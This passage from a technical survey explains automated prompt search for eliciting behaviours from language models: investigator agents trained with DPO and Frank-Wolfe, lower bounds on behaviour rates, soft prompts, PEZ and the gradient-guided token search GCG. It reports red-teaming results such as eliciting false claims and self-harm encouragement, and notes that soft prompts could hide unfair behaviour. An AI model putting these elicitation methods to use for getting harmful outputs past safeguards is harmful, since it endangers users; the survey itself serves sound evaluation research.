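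The method relies on the model tending to produce the rest of the target behaviour once it has produced the opening, which is plausible because every later token depends on the earlier ones. The strength of this tendency will vary with the behaviour and the prompt, and the score does not measure it. In an experiment with openings as targets, Li and colleagues therefore required the output to continue past the opening and added a judge's score for the full output to the reward.

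### Forward and reverse cross-entropy

We can specify a target distribution ξ over outputs instead of one text, for instance the answers a particular group of people would give. We can compare this distribution with the model's outputs in two ways, which favour different prompts.

The forward cross-entropy is the average of −log p(y | z) over texts y drawn from the target distribution. Minimising it fits the model to the target, and with a single target text y* it reduces to the surrogate above. The reverse cross-entropy is the average of −log ξ(y) over texts y drawn from the prompted model. Minimising it pushes the model towards outputs that are likely under the target distribution.

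Baker and colleagues use the reverse form. They set U(y) = log ξ(y), which makes the negative of the reverse cross-entropy a true objective J in the sense of this report's definition. They contrast it with the forward form that Genewein and colleagues (2025) minimise for the same kind of model. An example with three possible outputs shows how far the two can disagree (lower is better for both):

| Prompt's output distribution | a | b | c | Forward | Reverse |
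|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the target | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Spread out | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.66 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.56 |

The forward score penalises the concentrated prompt heavily for almost never producing b, but penalises the spread-out prompt only lightly, even though a quarter of its outputs are the unwanted c. The reverse score does the opposite. The concentrated prompt even gets a better reverse score than a prompt that reproduces the target exactly, because the lowest possible reverse score, 0.51, comes from producing a every time. When all outputs are equally likely under the target, every prompt gets the same reverse score. For the fair-coin targets that Baker and colleagues considered, that score would have been −2.77, so they left those targets out of their experiments.

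The forward form is better when the variety of a behaviour matters, such as the full range of answers in a population, while the reverse form is better when an experimenter wants a typical instance as reliably as possible. The forward form is also easier to compute, because it needs only a supply of target texts and one pass of the model over each. The reverse form is an average over the model's own outputs, so outside toy cases it brings back the sampling problem that a target text was meant to avoid.

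### Investigator agents

A separate search for every target text repeats much of the same work. Li and colleagues instead train a language model, which they call an investigator, to read a target text y and write a prompt z that elicits it. The reward is log p(y | z) under the model being studied. They add two terms, one for variety and one for fluency, so that the investigator maximises

E[log p(y | z)] + β₁ × (entropy of its prompts) − β₂ × E[−log p(z)].

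Entropy is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts, and −log p(z) is large when the studied model assigns the prompt z a low probability, as it does with gibberish.

These terms have a neat interpretation when β₁ and β₂ are both 1. By Bayes' rule, log p(y | z) + log p(z) = log p(y) + log p(z | y), and substituting this turns the objective into

log p(y) − KL(investigator's prompts ‖ p(z | y)).

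Only the KL term depends on the investigator, so the best investigator samples from the posterior p(z | y). It writes each prompt in proportion to how often that prompt precedes y in text generated by the studied model. Smaller values of β₁ and β₂ give more weight to the likelihood of the target and less to whether the prompt is natural.

The investigator is first trained as a reverse model, which writes a prompt for a given output. Producing an output from a prompt is easier than finding a prompt for an output, so Li and colleagues start from prompts to generate the training data. In their main test, they had Llama-3.1 8B greedily continue each of a million passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, then trained the investigator to write each passage given its continuation. The reverse model writes prompts on the right topic, but few of them make the target likely.

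The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons. For each target, the investigator writes several prompts, five in this test. The program computes p(y | z) for each and forms pairs of a better prompt z₁ and a worse prompt z₂. Training then maximises

log σ(β[log(π(z₁ | y)/π₀(z₁ | y)) − log(π(z₂ | y)/π₀(z₂ | y))]),

where π is the investigator, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, and σ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This makes the better prompt likelier relative to the worse one, while β controls how far the investigator moves from the copy. The size of the difference plays no part: a pair with target likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.1 counts as much as a pair with 0.2 and 0.000001.

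DPO raises the likelihood but makes the prompts alike, and some runs settled on the "repeat after me" trick. For the last stage, Li and colleagues adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a classical method that optimises a complicated objective by solving a series of simpler approximations to it and averaging the solutions. Each round trains a new investigator by DPO with the reward

log p(y | z) − λ log π̄(z | y),

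where π̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds and λ = β₁ − β₂. A prompt that the earlier investigators would readily write has a high π̄ and loses reward. With λ = 0.5, suppose that a "repeat after me" prompt has a target log-likelihood of −1 and a log-probability of −10 under π̄. Its reward is 4. A new kind of prompt with a worse log-likelihood of −3 but a log-probability of −40 gets 17. In one case the target was "most inexhaustible source of magic", and a later round found the prompt "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our".

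Li and colleagues tested each stage on 4,096 continuations of web passages that the investigator had not seen. The scores are target log-likelihoods, so values nearer zero are better:

| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse model | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Average of four Frank-Wolfe rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

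DPO alone has the best average, but the more varied mixture does better when the experimenter can try several prompts and keep the best, as evaluators usually do. A longer run of nine rounds improved little after about the fourth.

### From a target text to a described behaviour

The methods so far require someone to supply the target text. When the behaviour is only a description, Li and colleagues write it as a rubric, which pairs a question about the output with the wanted answer. A judge model then gives the probability of that answer. One investigator reads the rubric and writes an output that the judge would accept. A second investigator, trained on target likelihood as above, reads that output and writes a prompt to elicit it.

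Optimising the prompt directly on the judge's score did much worse than the two-step method, even though that score is what the experimenter will measure. In a comparison on rubrics generated from ordinary chat data, direct DPO on the judge's score reached an average log-probability of −1.13 for the wanted answer, no better than the reverse model without any DPO. The two-step method reached −0.70, slightly better than the prompts from which the rubrics had been generated (−0.77). This was an early experiment, and Li and colleagues did not investigate the cause. A likely reason is that the judge's score barely differs between two prompts when neither comes close to eliciting the behaviour, while the likelihood of a concrete text always differs a little. If so, optimising the surrogate gave better results on the experimenter's own measure because the surrogate was easier to optimise, despite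 the gap between it and the true objective.

Their best-known result with this method is an 85% success rate at eliciting false claims. The claims came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each question, they took a wrong answer and used the rubric "Does the response support the following question-answer pair", with "Yes" as the wanted answer, which gave 3,600 rubrics. Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct was both the model under study and the judge during training, and a language model also judged the final results.

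The 85.2% reflects the best of 25 prompts that the investigator wrote for each rubric. If every prompt succeeded independently with the same probability, a 7.4% success rate per prompt would be enough to produce it. Pooling the 75 prompts from three rounds raised the figure to 93%. Taking the best of 25 also gives the judge 25 chances to accept an output wrongly. A judge that did so 1% of the time would do so at least once for 22% of the rubrics.

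Most of the 85% was there before any optimisation of the likelihood. The reverse model alone scored 81.7% and adding DPO raised this to 83.7%, so DPO and Frank-Wolfe together added 3.5 points. Li and colleagues compared the full method only with these earlier stages, so it is unclear how often the model would make the same false claims if asked the TruthfulQA question directly.

Some of the successes are also debatable. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account of having been bitten, and the model continued the story by describing an enzyme in vampire saliva. The output supports the false claim, as the rubric demands, but I would count it as fiction rather than a factual error.

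### A lower bound on the rate of a behaviour

The two-step method still aims at one output at a time, so it inherits the preference for A over B. A more general surrogate uses many example outputs at once. Let q be a distribution over outputs that all show the behaviour, and let p_S be the prompted model's own distribution restricted to such outputs. For any output y that shows the behaviour, p(y | z) = J(z) × p_S(y | z). Taking logarithms, subtracting log q(y) and averaging over y drawn from q gives

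E[log p(y | z) − log q(y)] = log J(z) − KL(q ‖ p_S).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is a lower bound on log J(z). The target likelihood is the special case in which q always produces the same text y*. The left side is then log p(y* | z), and the KL divergence is −log s(z), the gap due to successful texts other than y*.

Using more examples can correct the ranking of A and B. Suppose there are 59 other successful texts, all as likely as one another under a given prompt, and q picks uniformly among all 60. The bound on J is then 0.022 for A and 0.60 for B. The bound for B is exact because B's successes have the same distribution as q. The bound for A is looser than the 0.10 from the single target, so it is worth computing both bounds and keeping the higher.

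Transluce built a prompt search around a lower bound of this sort in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). A summary on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, describes the PRopensity BOund (PRBO) as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses satisfy criteria written in natural language. Transluce used the PRBO to guide reinforcement learning agents that wrote realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The agents found previously unknown behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. A bound of this sort can account for how much a response satisfies the criteria because, for any utility U that is never negative, adding log U(y) inside the average still gives a lower bound on log J, by Jensen's inequality.

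The bound helps with rare behaviours because the examples come from q, which shows the behaviour often, and the studied model only has to assign them probabilities. Suppose that two prompts elicit a behaviour at rates of one in a million and one in 100,000. A modest sample of outputs would give an estimated rate of zero for both. Instead, we can draw examples from another source, such as the same model with an added instruction to show the behaviour, and discard the outputs that don't show it. One pass over each remaining example gives log p(y | z). If the KL is 2 for both prompts, the bounds are −15.8 and −13.5, so the search can rank the prompts before either has produced the behaviour.

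That calculation assumed equal KLs. When they differ, the search may again favour a prompt merely because its rare successes resemble the examples. A tenfold difference in rate changes the log rate by only 2.3, so a small difference between the KLs can reverse the order.

Measurements suggest that the bound can be far too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 user messages, which gave them true samples of p_S for behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. They then tested ways to build q that take little compute. In one task, the behaviour was profanity in reply to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged", and its true rate was 5.6 in 100,000. Choosing among system prompts gave a q with a KL of 25.2, which makes the bound valid but about 90 billion times too low. Training a model on real examples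 cut the KL to 4.3 but took 3.7 million model runs. That many ordinary samples would contain about 200 instances, enough to measure the rate directly.

A loose bound can still be a good signal for choosing between options. Xun and colleagues compared four signals for picking the best q from a set of candidates, and an estimate of log J − KL worked best. This is encouraging, but choosing q is an easier use of the bound than prompt search. When the studied prompt is fixed, J is constant, so the q with the lowest KL always has the highest bound. In a search over prompts, both J and the KL change.

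Averaging the ratio p(y | z)/q(y) without the logarithm would give an unbiased estimate of J, provided that q can produce every successful output. This is importance sampling, and its weakness is high variance. For example, an output with probability 0.001 under the model and 0.000001 under q has a weight of 1,000 but appears on average once in a million draws, so nearly every sample misses it and underestimates J by 0.001. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-covering. The logarithm shrinks such weights, which makes the bound much steadier to estimate, but the outputs that q rarely produces still increase the KL.

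Once a search has found a prompt with a reasonably high rate, neither method is necessary. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) elicited over 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour from six open-weight models, then estimated the rate of each by sampling many fresh responses. Some appeared in about 1% of responses and others almost every time. For a pattern with a 1% rate, a thousand responses are enough to estimate the rate to within about a third of its value. However, sampling measures only how often a judge accepts the output, and an early version of the paper's self-harm judge accepted advice to apply ice to the skin.

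## Continuous prompts and their conversion to text

A soft prompt consists of vectors rather than tokens, so experimenters with access to the network can optimise it by gradient descent. To get a text prompt, they must then convert the trained vectors into tokens.

### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes the simplest version. The n tokens of an input become a matrix with n rows, one embedding per row. Prompt tuning places p trainable rows in front of them, and all p + n rows pass through the network as usual. For each labelled example, the program computes the log-likelihood of the correct answer and uses backpropagation to find its gradient with respect to the p rows. Training updates only those rows, not the network's weights or the ordinary token embeddings. The surrogate is therefore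 the average log-likelihood of the correct answer over a sample of examples, evaluated at a continuous prompt, which combines three of the five substitutions.

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5 models with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. They normally trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps. For the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, this meant training 409,600 numbers. Prompt tuning matched fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, in that model but did worse in smaller ones. The largest model did well even with a single trained vector, whereas most of the others needed more.

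A prompt-tuned T5 also beat a GPT-3 model over 220 times its size that was given a few examples in its prompt. The soft prompt had the advantage of being trained on the full labelled dataset, which would not fit in GPT-3's prompt. Lester and colleagues also used the same development sets to decide when to stop training and to report results, so the scores are probably a little too high.

T5's original training teaches it to begin every output with a special marker, and a soft prompt often could not override this. On many tasks, the mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label and scored 0%. Training the models further on ordinary text before tuning the prompts fixed the problem.

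*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds trained vectors at every layer of the transformer. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every position, which later positions use. In prompt tuning, only the input vectors are trained, and the network computes the keys and values from them. Prefix tuning learns the keys and values of the prefix positions themselves, with the same log-likelihood objective and frozen weights. This gives it more freedom than prompt tuning, but training the keys and values directly was unstable. Li and Liang instead trained a smaller matrix along with a network that expands it into the prefix, then discarded the network after training. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the benefit to how this expansion ties keys and values together, which reduces the number of examples needed.

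On three datasets for describing tables in words, prefix tuning GPT-2 worked about as well as fine-tuning it, while training only 0.1% as many parameters. Prefix tuning was weaker at summarising news articles with another model, BART, scoring 35.05 against fine-tuning's 37.25 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A larger prefix, with 2% as many parameters as the model, reached 36.05.

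These results did not hold up on later models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen et al., 2025) reports that few developers still use prefix tuning and that methods such as LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, have replaced it. Across six tests with few examples, the paper's own method beat prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1, so prefix tuning trailed LoRA by about 21 points. The paper promotes a rival method, but its comparison is consistent with the decline in use. For prompt search, soft prompts matter more as an intermediate step towards text than as a way of adapting models.

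### The relaxation and the cost of snapping

Looking up the embeddings of a hard prompt gives a matrix that a soft search could also have chosen. Every hard prompt is therefore a soft prompt too, and allowing all soft prompts of the same length is a relaxation, meaning an enlargement of the set over which we search. Let s* be the best soft prompt, h* the best hard prompt, and ŝ the text that we get by snapping s*. Then

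J(s*) ≥ J(h*) ≥ J(ŝ),

and the total loss on snapping has two parts:

J(s*) − J(ŝ) = [J(s*) − J(h*)] + [J(h*) − J(ŝ)].

The first bracket is the score lost by requiring text, which no conversion method can avoid. The second is the regret of the snapped prompt. Because h* is unknown, we can measure only their sum, but the sum is an upper bound on the regret. If the best soft prompt scores 0.90 and its snapped text scores 0.85, no hard prompt of that length can beat the snapped text by more than 0.05.

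The bound holds only if s* is the best soft prompt. Gradient ascent stops at a local optimum, and a hard prompt elsewhere may score higher. For the same reason, text that elicits the behaviour may exist even if a soft search fails.

One good reason to accept this weakness is that the exact problem is also hard. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the hard prompt of limited length with the highest target likelihood is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so it does not establish how hard the search is for any particular language model.

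The usual way to snap a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. This can fail badly because the network may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose that the prompt is a single vector with two coordinates and that

J(v) = exp(−10(v₁ − 1)² − 0.1(v₂ − 1)²).

The best vector is (1, 1), where J is 1. The vocabulary has three tokens: "blue" at (0.5, 1), "red" at (0, 0) and "green" at (1, 3). "Blue" is nearest to the best vector, at a distance of 0.5, but it differs in the sensitive coordinate and scores only 0.08. "Green" is farthest, at a distance of 2, but scores 0.67. Snapping to the nearest token lowers J by 0.92, of which 0.33 is unavoidable because the prompt must be text and 0.59 is regret from choosing "blue" instead of "green".

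Snapping can also fail when some text scores almost as well as the soft prompt. For example, a prompt might have two positions, holding numbers u and v between 0 and 1, with tokens only at 0 and 1. If the score is J = 1 − 0.8(v − u − 0.1)², a search can reach the maximum of 1 at u = 0.45 and v = 0.55. Snapping then moves u to 0 and v to 1, which lowers the score to 0.35, although using the same token twice would score 0.99. The score drops because J depends on the difference between u and v, and snapping moves them the same distance in opposite directions.

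### Soft prompts that snap to unrelated text

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how little the nearest text may have to do with what a soft prompt does. They collected 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. For each text and each of five classification tasks, they trained a soft prompt for GPT-2 Large to minimise

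task loss + 0.01 × squared distance from the text's embeddings, averaged over positions.

Each search started at the embeddings of the chosen text. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length without the distance term. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Task | Accuracy without the distance term | Accuracy when held near unrelated text | Word overlap between snapped and chosen text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
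| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, 5 classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC (type of answer) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One soft prompt classified film reviews into five classes with 50.5% accuracy, slightly above the average for unconstrained prompts, even though its nearest text was a line of computer code for limiting a number to a range. Holding a prompt's vectors near a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6%, about as much as holding them near irrelevant text. Larger models lost less accuracy, with a drop on SST-2 of 0.2% in the largest GPT-2 and 1.2% in the smallest. With very short prompts of four tokens, the search could not both solve the task and stay near the chosen text.

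The accuracies in the table are for the soft prompts before snapping, but we can still infer that snapping discards what makes them work. The same 62 texts were used for every task, so soft prompts that solve quite different tasks snap to nearly the same words, and those words cannot distinguish the tasks. This is possible because each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors in a region of embedding space, and a deep network can respond very differently to vectors in the same region.

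The experiment shows that such prompts exist, but its distance term steered the search towards them, so it does not show that ordinary prompt tuning produces prompts whose nearest text is unrelated to the task. In ordinary tuning, the starting point does seem to influence the nearest text. When Lester and colleagues started from the embeddings of the class labels, the labels usually remained the nearest tokens after training. A sensible-looking nearest text may therefore reflect only where the search began. Khashabi and colleagues also warn that a developer could use a harmless nearest text to hide what a soft prompt does, such as ranking CVs unfairly.

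### Projecting during the search

If snapping at the end is unreliable, the search can snap at every step. The simplest method updates the vectors, replaces each with its nearest token, and continues from there, but it easily gets stuck. For example, if the tokens are at 0 and 1 and each update moves the vector by 0.2, a search that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, snaps back to 0, and repeats this forever.

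The PEZ algorithm, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, avoids this by keeping a continuous copy of the prompt. At each step it

1. snaps the continuous copy to the nearest tokens,
2. computes the gradient of the loss at the snapped prompt,
3. applies that gradient to the continuous copy, which stays unsnapped.

In the example, the copy moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where it snaps to the token at 1. The loss is always computed on actual text, so the final conversion doesn't change it. But the gradient at 0 still describes only small moves, and the token at 1 may not be better.

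Wen and colleagues compared PEZ on GPT-2 Large with two methods that snap the prompt itself at every step, a variant of AutoPrompt and FluentPrompt, which also adds random noise. Each found ten tokens to place before the input:

| Prompt | SST-2 accuracy | AGNews accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (task template only) | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| AutoPrompt variant | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 74.6% |
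| PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% |
| Soft prompt | 93.4% | 92.8% |

On both tasks, PEZ achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's improvement over the bare template. The remaining difference on AGNews is almost 16 percentage points. Some of it is probably unavoidable when the prompt must be text, and some is regret, because a better ten-token prompt may exist that none of the three searches found.

In another experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the surrogate was less reliable, the ordering reversed and hard prompts did better than soft ones. They searched for prompts that would make Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reproduce a given picture. To avoid running the generator during the search, they maximised the similarity between prompt and picture according to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They then generated images from the prompts and measured their similarity to the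 original with a larger CLIP model. Hard prompts of eight tokens scored between 0.60 and 0.71 on four datasets, and soft prompts of the same length scored between 0.41 and 0.55.

The soft search could have returned any of those hard prompts, so its lower scores must come from the surrogate or from a poor search. Wen and colleagues also found that longer hard prompts kept improving the surrogate score, while the generated images were best at about 16 tokens, which suggests that the surrogate is at least part of the cause. Requiring the prompt to be text limits how far a search can exploit a surrogate's errors, but when the surrogate is good, as in the classification tests, it mostly reduces accuracy.

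### What a prefix can change in a frozen network

Even with complete freedom over its vectors, a soft prompt cannot do everything that training the weights can do. The reason lies in attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. An attention head gives each earlier position j a similarity score sⱼ, divides the scores by their sum to get weights, and outputs the weighted average o of the value vectors vⱼ. Suppose we add prefix positions with scores tₖ and values wₖ. The sum now includes the new scores, and the output becomes

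o′ = (1 − α)o + Σₖ αₖwₖ, where αₖ = tₖ / (Σⱼ sⱼ + Σₖ tₖ) and α = Σₖ αₖ.

The prefix shrinks the original attention output and adds a term of its own, but it doesn't change the relative attention weights of the original positions. If two words have scores of 3 and 1, they receive attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Adding a prefix vector with a score of 4 reduces these to 0.375 and 0.125, which is still a ratio of 3 to 1. Changing the ratio requires changing the network's parameters.

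Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) conclude in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that prompting and prefix tuning cannot learn tasks that require new attention patterns, and are therefore strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, although the embedding space is more expressive than the token space. The same limit applies to hard prompts, since every hard prompt is also a soft prompt.

The identity is exact for a single attention layer. In a deep network, the prefix alters the first layer's output, and later layers compute their similarity scores from that altered output, so the ratios there can change. Wang and colleagues measured attention patterns in large language models and found that prefixes changed them considerably, but performance was still poor. They attribute the poor performance to the size of α. If all similarity scores are equal, a prefix of 10 vectors gets half the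 weight beside a 10-token input but only 1% beside a 990-token input. Lengthening the prefix to 990 vectors would leave only 1% for a 10-token input. Training can raise a prefix's scores, so this dilution is not inevitable, but it would explain why prefix tuning became less competitive as models began to write long chains of reasoning.

Some theorems seem to contradict these limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that soft prompts can make a transformer approximate any function in a broad class to any chosen accuracy, but the proof constructs a special transformer for each class and accuracy. The same paper finds limitations for other transformers. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that such constructions do not describe the pretrained models people use. A later proof needs only one attention head, but *On the Universality of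 Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that it does not show that training would find the right prefix.

Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer, even one built for the purpose, can produce every possible set of answers from hard prompts of limited length. For example, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.8 × 10⁴⁶ ten-token prompts, but 157 yes-or-no questions have about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ possible answer patterns. Under greedy decoding each prompt produces one pattern, so ten-token prompts cannot produce them all. This counting argument doesn't restrict soft prompts, because there are infinitely many of them.

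### Four kinds of prefix on the same network

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, chose a setting small enough to search all the hard prompts. They trained a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin whose bias they drew uniformly at random. They then looked for a prefix of six elements that would improve predictions for one particular coin, which lands heads 20% of the time. The prefixes came from four sets:

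- A hard prefix is a sequence of six actual flips. There are only 64, so they tried them all.
- A simplex prefix may mix heads and tails in each position, for example 30% heads and 70% tails.
- A real-valued prefix allows any two numbers in place of those percentages, including negative ones.
- An embedding-space prefix, which is prompt tuning, allows any 128-number vector in each position and so has 768 free numbers in total.

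Once the network has embedded their elements, each set contains the previous one, so the best achievable score can't fall from one set to the next. For the three continuous sets, the search ran for 1,000 gradient steps on sequences of 50 flips and was repeated ten times. Every prefix was tested on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips, and the network's predictions were compared with those of someone who knows the coin's bias.

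In both networks, the embedding-space prefix reached the best possible performance, while the best hard prefix and the simplex and real-valued prefixes fell short. Hard prefixes are limited partly because six flips can produce only a few different estimates. An ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). After six flips this is 0.125 with no heads and 0.25 with one, so no hard prefix of that length gives 0.2. Embedding-space vectors can put the network into internal states that no sequence of six flips would produce. The network's predictions with these vectors remained good well beyond the 50 flips used in the search, so the unusual states did not disrupt later processing.

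The advantage over real-valued prefixes may not hold for language models. Here the two-token vocabulary limited real-valued prefixes to a small part of the 128-dimensional embedding space. A language model usually has many more tokens than embedding dimensions. If its token embeddings span the space, weighted combinations of them can produce any vector, so the two kinds of prefix are equivalent.

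When the target was a mixture, with each sequence coming from either a 20% coin or an 80% coin, no embedding-space prefix reached the best possible performance in either network, even when lengthened to 25 elements. The Bayesian theory in the same paper predicts this limit for hard prompts. Training all the weights did reach the best possible performance, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

Genewein and colleagues then repeated the search on untrained networks with random weights. With an embedding-space prefix, the untrained transformer predicted coins of unknown bias nearly as well as the ideal predictor and did fairly well on the mixture of two coins. The other three kinds of prefix were ineffective, and no prefix had much effect on the untrained LSTM. Predictions deteriorated quickly after the 50 flips used in the search, unlike those of the trained networks. Still, success with a soft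 prompt does not by itself show that a network acquired an ability in training.

It is unclear how far this extends beyond simple tasks. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) addresses the question theoretically. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had earlier applied prefix tuning to a randomly initialised GPT-2, which did barely better than always guessing the most common class.

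## Gradient-guided token replacement

Projection methods such as PEZ follow the gradient to a new token without checking that the token improves the prompt. Another family of methods keeps the prompt as text throughout and uses the gradient only to pick promising replacements for single tokens. These methods then run the model with those replacements to see which works best.

### Predicting the effect of a replacement

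A one-hot vector has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token it represents and 0 for all the others. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, gives the token's embedding. The multiplication also works with fractional entries, so backpropagation can compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry, including the zeros. The loss, L, is the quantity to minimise, such as the negative log-likelihood of a target text.

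Replacing token a with token b at position i changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If the derivatives stayed the same along the way, the change in loss would be the difference between two of them. This gives the first-order approximation

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂L/∂xᵢ(a) = (e(b) − e(a)) · gᵢ,

where xᵢ(b) is the entry for token b at position i, e(b) is the embedding of b, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i.

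*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this formula to find the single-character changes that most increase a text classifier's loss. One forward and one backward pass give the predicted change in loss for every replacement at every position. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million possible single-token replacements, so computing the exact loss for each would take about a million forward passes.

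*AutoPrompt* (2020) applied the approximation to prompts, ranking the whole vocabulary at one position and taking the k best tokens as candidates. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, shortlists tokens at every position and tests a random sample of the resulting prompts.

### One iteration of greedy coordinate search

In the GCG version, each iteration has four steps:

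1. Compute the gradient at the current prompt.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest predicted loss.
3. Draw B replacements at random from the shortlists and compute the exact loss of each resulting prompt.
4. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss.

Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used this search to make models answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In one case, the passage claimed that the BBC develops macOS, but the model kept answering Apple. The search looked for 20 tokens to add after the passage that would make the model answer BBC. With k = 256, the shortlists for the 20 positions contain 5,120 replacements in total, and the program tested 512 of them per iteration. Over 100 iterations it computed 51,200 exact losses, far fewer than it would need to test every token in the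 vocabulary once at each position.

We can follow the steps by hand if the prompt is four bits, x₁ to x₄, and the loss is (7x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 3)². The search starts at 0000, where the loss is 9, and tests the two bit flips with the lowest predicted losses.

| Bit flipped | Predicted change at 0000 | Actual change at 0000 | Predicted change at 0100 | Actual change at 0100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
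| 1 | −42 | +7 | +14 | +63 |
| 2 | −24 | −8 | −8 | +8 |
| 3 | −6 | −5 | +2 | +3 |
| 4 | +6 | +7 | −2 | −1 |

At 0000 the program tests bits 1 and 2. Bit 1 has the best prediction, but flipping it would raise the loss to 16. Flipping bit 2 lowers the loss to 1, so the program moves to 0100. There it tests bits 2 and 4. The top prediction, for bit 2, is wrong again, and flipping bit 4 lowers the loss to 0.

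The program uses the linear prediction, a surrogate, only to shortlist candidates, and then chooses between them by their exact loss. A bad prediction can therefore waste an evaluation or keep a better candidate off the shortlist, but it can't cause the program to accept a worse prompt. With a shortlist of one, the program would test bit 1, reject it, and stay at 0000.

This protection requires comparing the candidates with the current prompt and with each other. At 0101, every flip raises the loss, so a program that always moves to the best new candidate, as the four steps above allow, would leave the optimum. Accepting a slightly worse prompt can help a search out of a dead end, so the simplest remedy is to let the search move but remember the best prompt it has found. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) does this by running several groups of prompts in parallel and reserving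 places for the best that each group has produced.

Shortlists are necessary because the gradient's predictions are often wrong. According to *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the token the gradient ranks first is the right replacement only 9% of the time, but the right one is in the top ten 58% of the time. *GlitchMiner* (2024) also notes that AutoPrompt and GCG rely on large batches of candidates to make up for inaccurate predictions.

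The exact check applies only to the loss that the program evaluates, which is usually itself a surrogate for J. When Ho and colleagues optimised the added tokens for the macOS question alone, the model answered BBC. But when they asked which country the developer of macOS is based in, it replied that it couldn't answer. The optimised tokens worked on such follow-up questions only when the loss included some of them.

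### Searches that skip the exact check

If the program always made the flip with the best prediction, it would go from 0000 to 1000. At 1000, flipping bit 1 back has the best prediction, so the program would alternate between the two prompts forever.

Some methods nevertheless rely on the prediction alone, usually to save time. When Ebrahimi and colleagues needed many altered texts to train a classifier, they made all the top-ranked flips at once after a single backward pass. This adds a second source of error, because the formula treats each flip separately. In the bit example, flipping bit 2 at 0000 lowers the loss by 8 and flipping bit 3 lowers it by 5, but flipping both lowers it by only 5. To test the classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a slower beam search that recomputes the gradient after each flip.

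In other cases, checking each candidate replacement exactly would take too much compute. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes replacing tokens in a model's written reasoning so that a student model trained on it learns less. The loss is the student's error after training, so an exact check would require training a student for every candidate. The method instead makes the replacement with the largest predicted effect and repeats.

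### Searching over the prompt and the output together

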